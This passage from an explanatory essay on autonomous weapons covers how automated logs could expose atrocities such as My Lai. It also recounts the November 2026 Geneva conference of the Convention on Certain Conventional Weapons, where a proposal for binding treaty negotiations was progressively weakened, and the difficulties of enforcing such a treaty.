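The objection does not apply to every atrocity, because governments do not plan them all. Nobody in Washington ordered the My Lai massacre. If an automatic report had reached the Pentagon that evening, the officers who covered up the massacre could not have kept it within the division, although senior officials might have chosen to hide it too. Such safeguards work best in a country whose leaders do not want massacres but whose officers are inclined to conceal them.

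Records can at best help later against a government that does plan a massacre. At Nuremberg, prosecutors built much of their case on the Nazi government's own documents. A Syrian military photographer known as Caesar smuggled out tens of thousands of pictures, many of them showing detainees who had died in President Assad's prisons, and a German court later used them as evidence. A dictator who expects to die in office may not care about later prosecution, but a thirty-year-old colonel has more reason to worry about it, because someone else may be in power when he is sixty.

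But Caesar and Ronald Haeberle, the army photographer at My Lai, were people with access to the files. If software fires the weapon, writes the log and files it, there may be nobody to carry the evidence out. An army that automates its weapons should therefore still have people read the logs, including some who don't work for the army.

### The treaty conference of November 2026

A government can repeal its own safeguards, which is one reason many states want international rules. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide whether to negotiate a binding agreement on autonomous weapons.

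Jurist, a legal news service, reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference, and that count includes states that were only open to negotiating. The campaign also claims that 130 countries support a treaty in general and that only about a dozen oppose one, including the United States, Israel and Russia.

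The United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a nonbinding text, for reasons set out in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). It holds that the laws of war already cover these weapons, and that states can adopt and update nonbinding rules faster as technology changes. It also argues, much as Arkin does, that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. Russia agreed that existing law was enough and raised procedural objections.

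The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank during the week.

| Time | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
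| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone understood |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

States agreed on the last of these. A group of experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and only afterwards will governments decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the result as a significant step forward, given the consensus rule. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. The critics have the stronger case because either Russia or the United States can veto a binding text again in 2028.

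Even a strong treaty would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for a person's approval before firing, and a software update could change that overnight. They would need access to the code and the logs, which armies guard closely.

States that want binding rules could negotiate them elsewhere, as others did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. A treaty without the main military powers can still make a weapon disreputable and persuade some armies to give it up, but their restraint may not last when they feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, decided to leave the landmine treaty.
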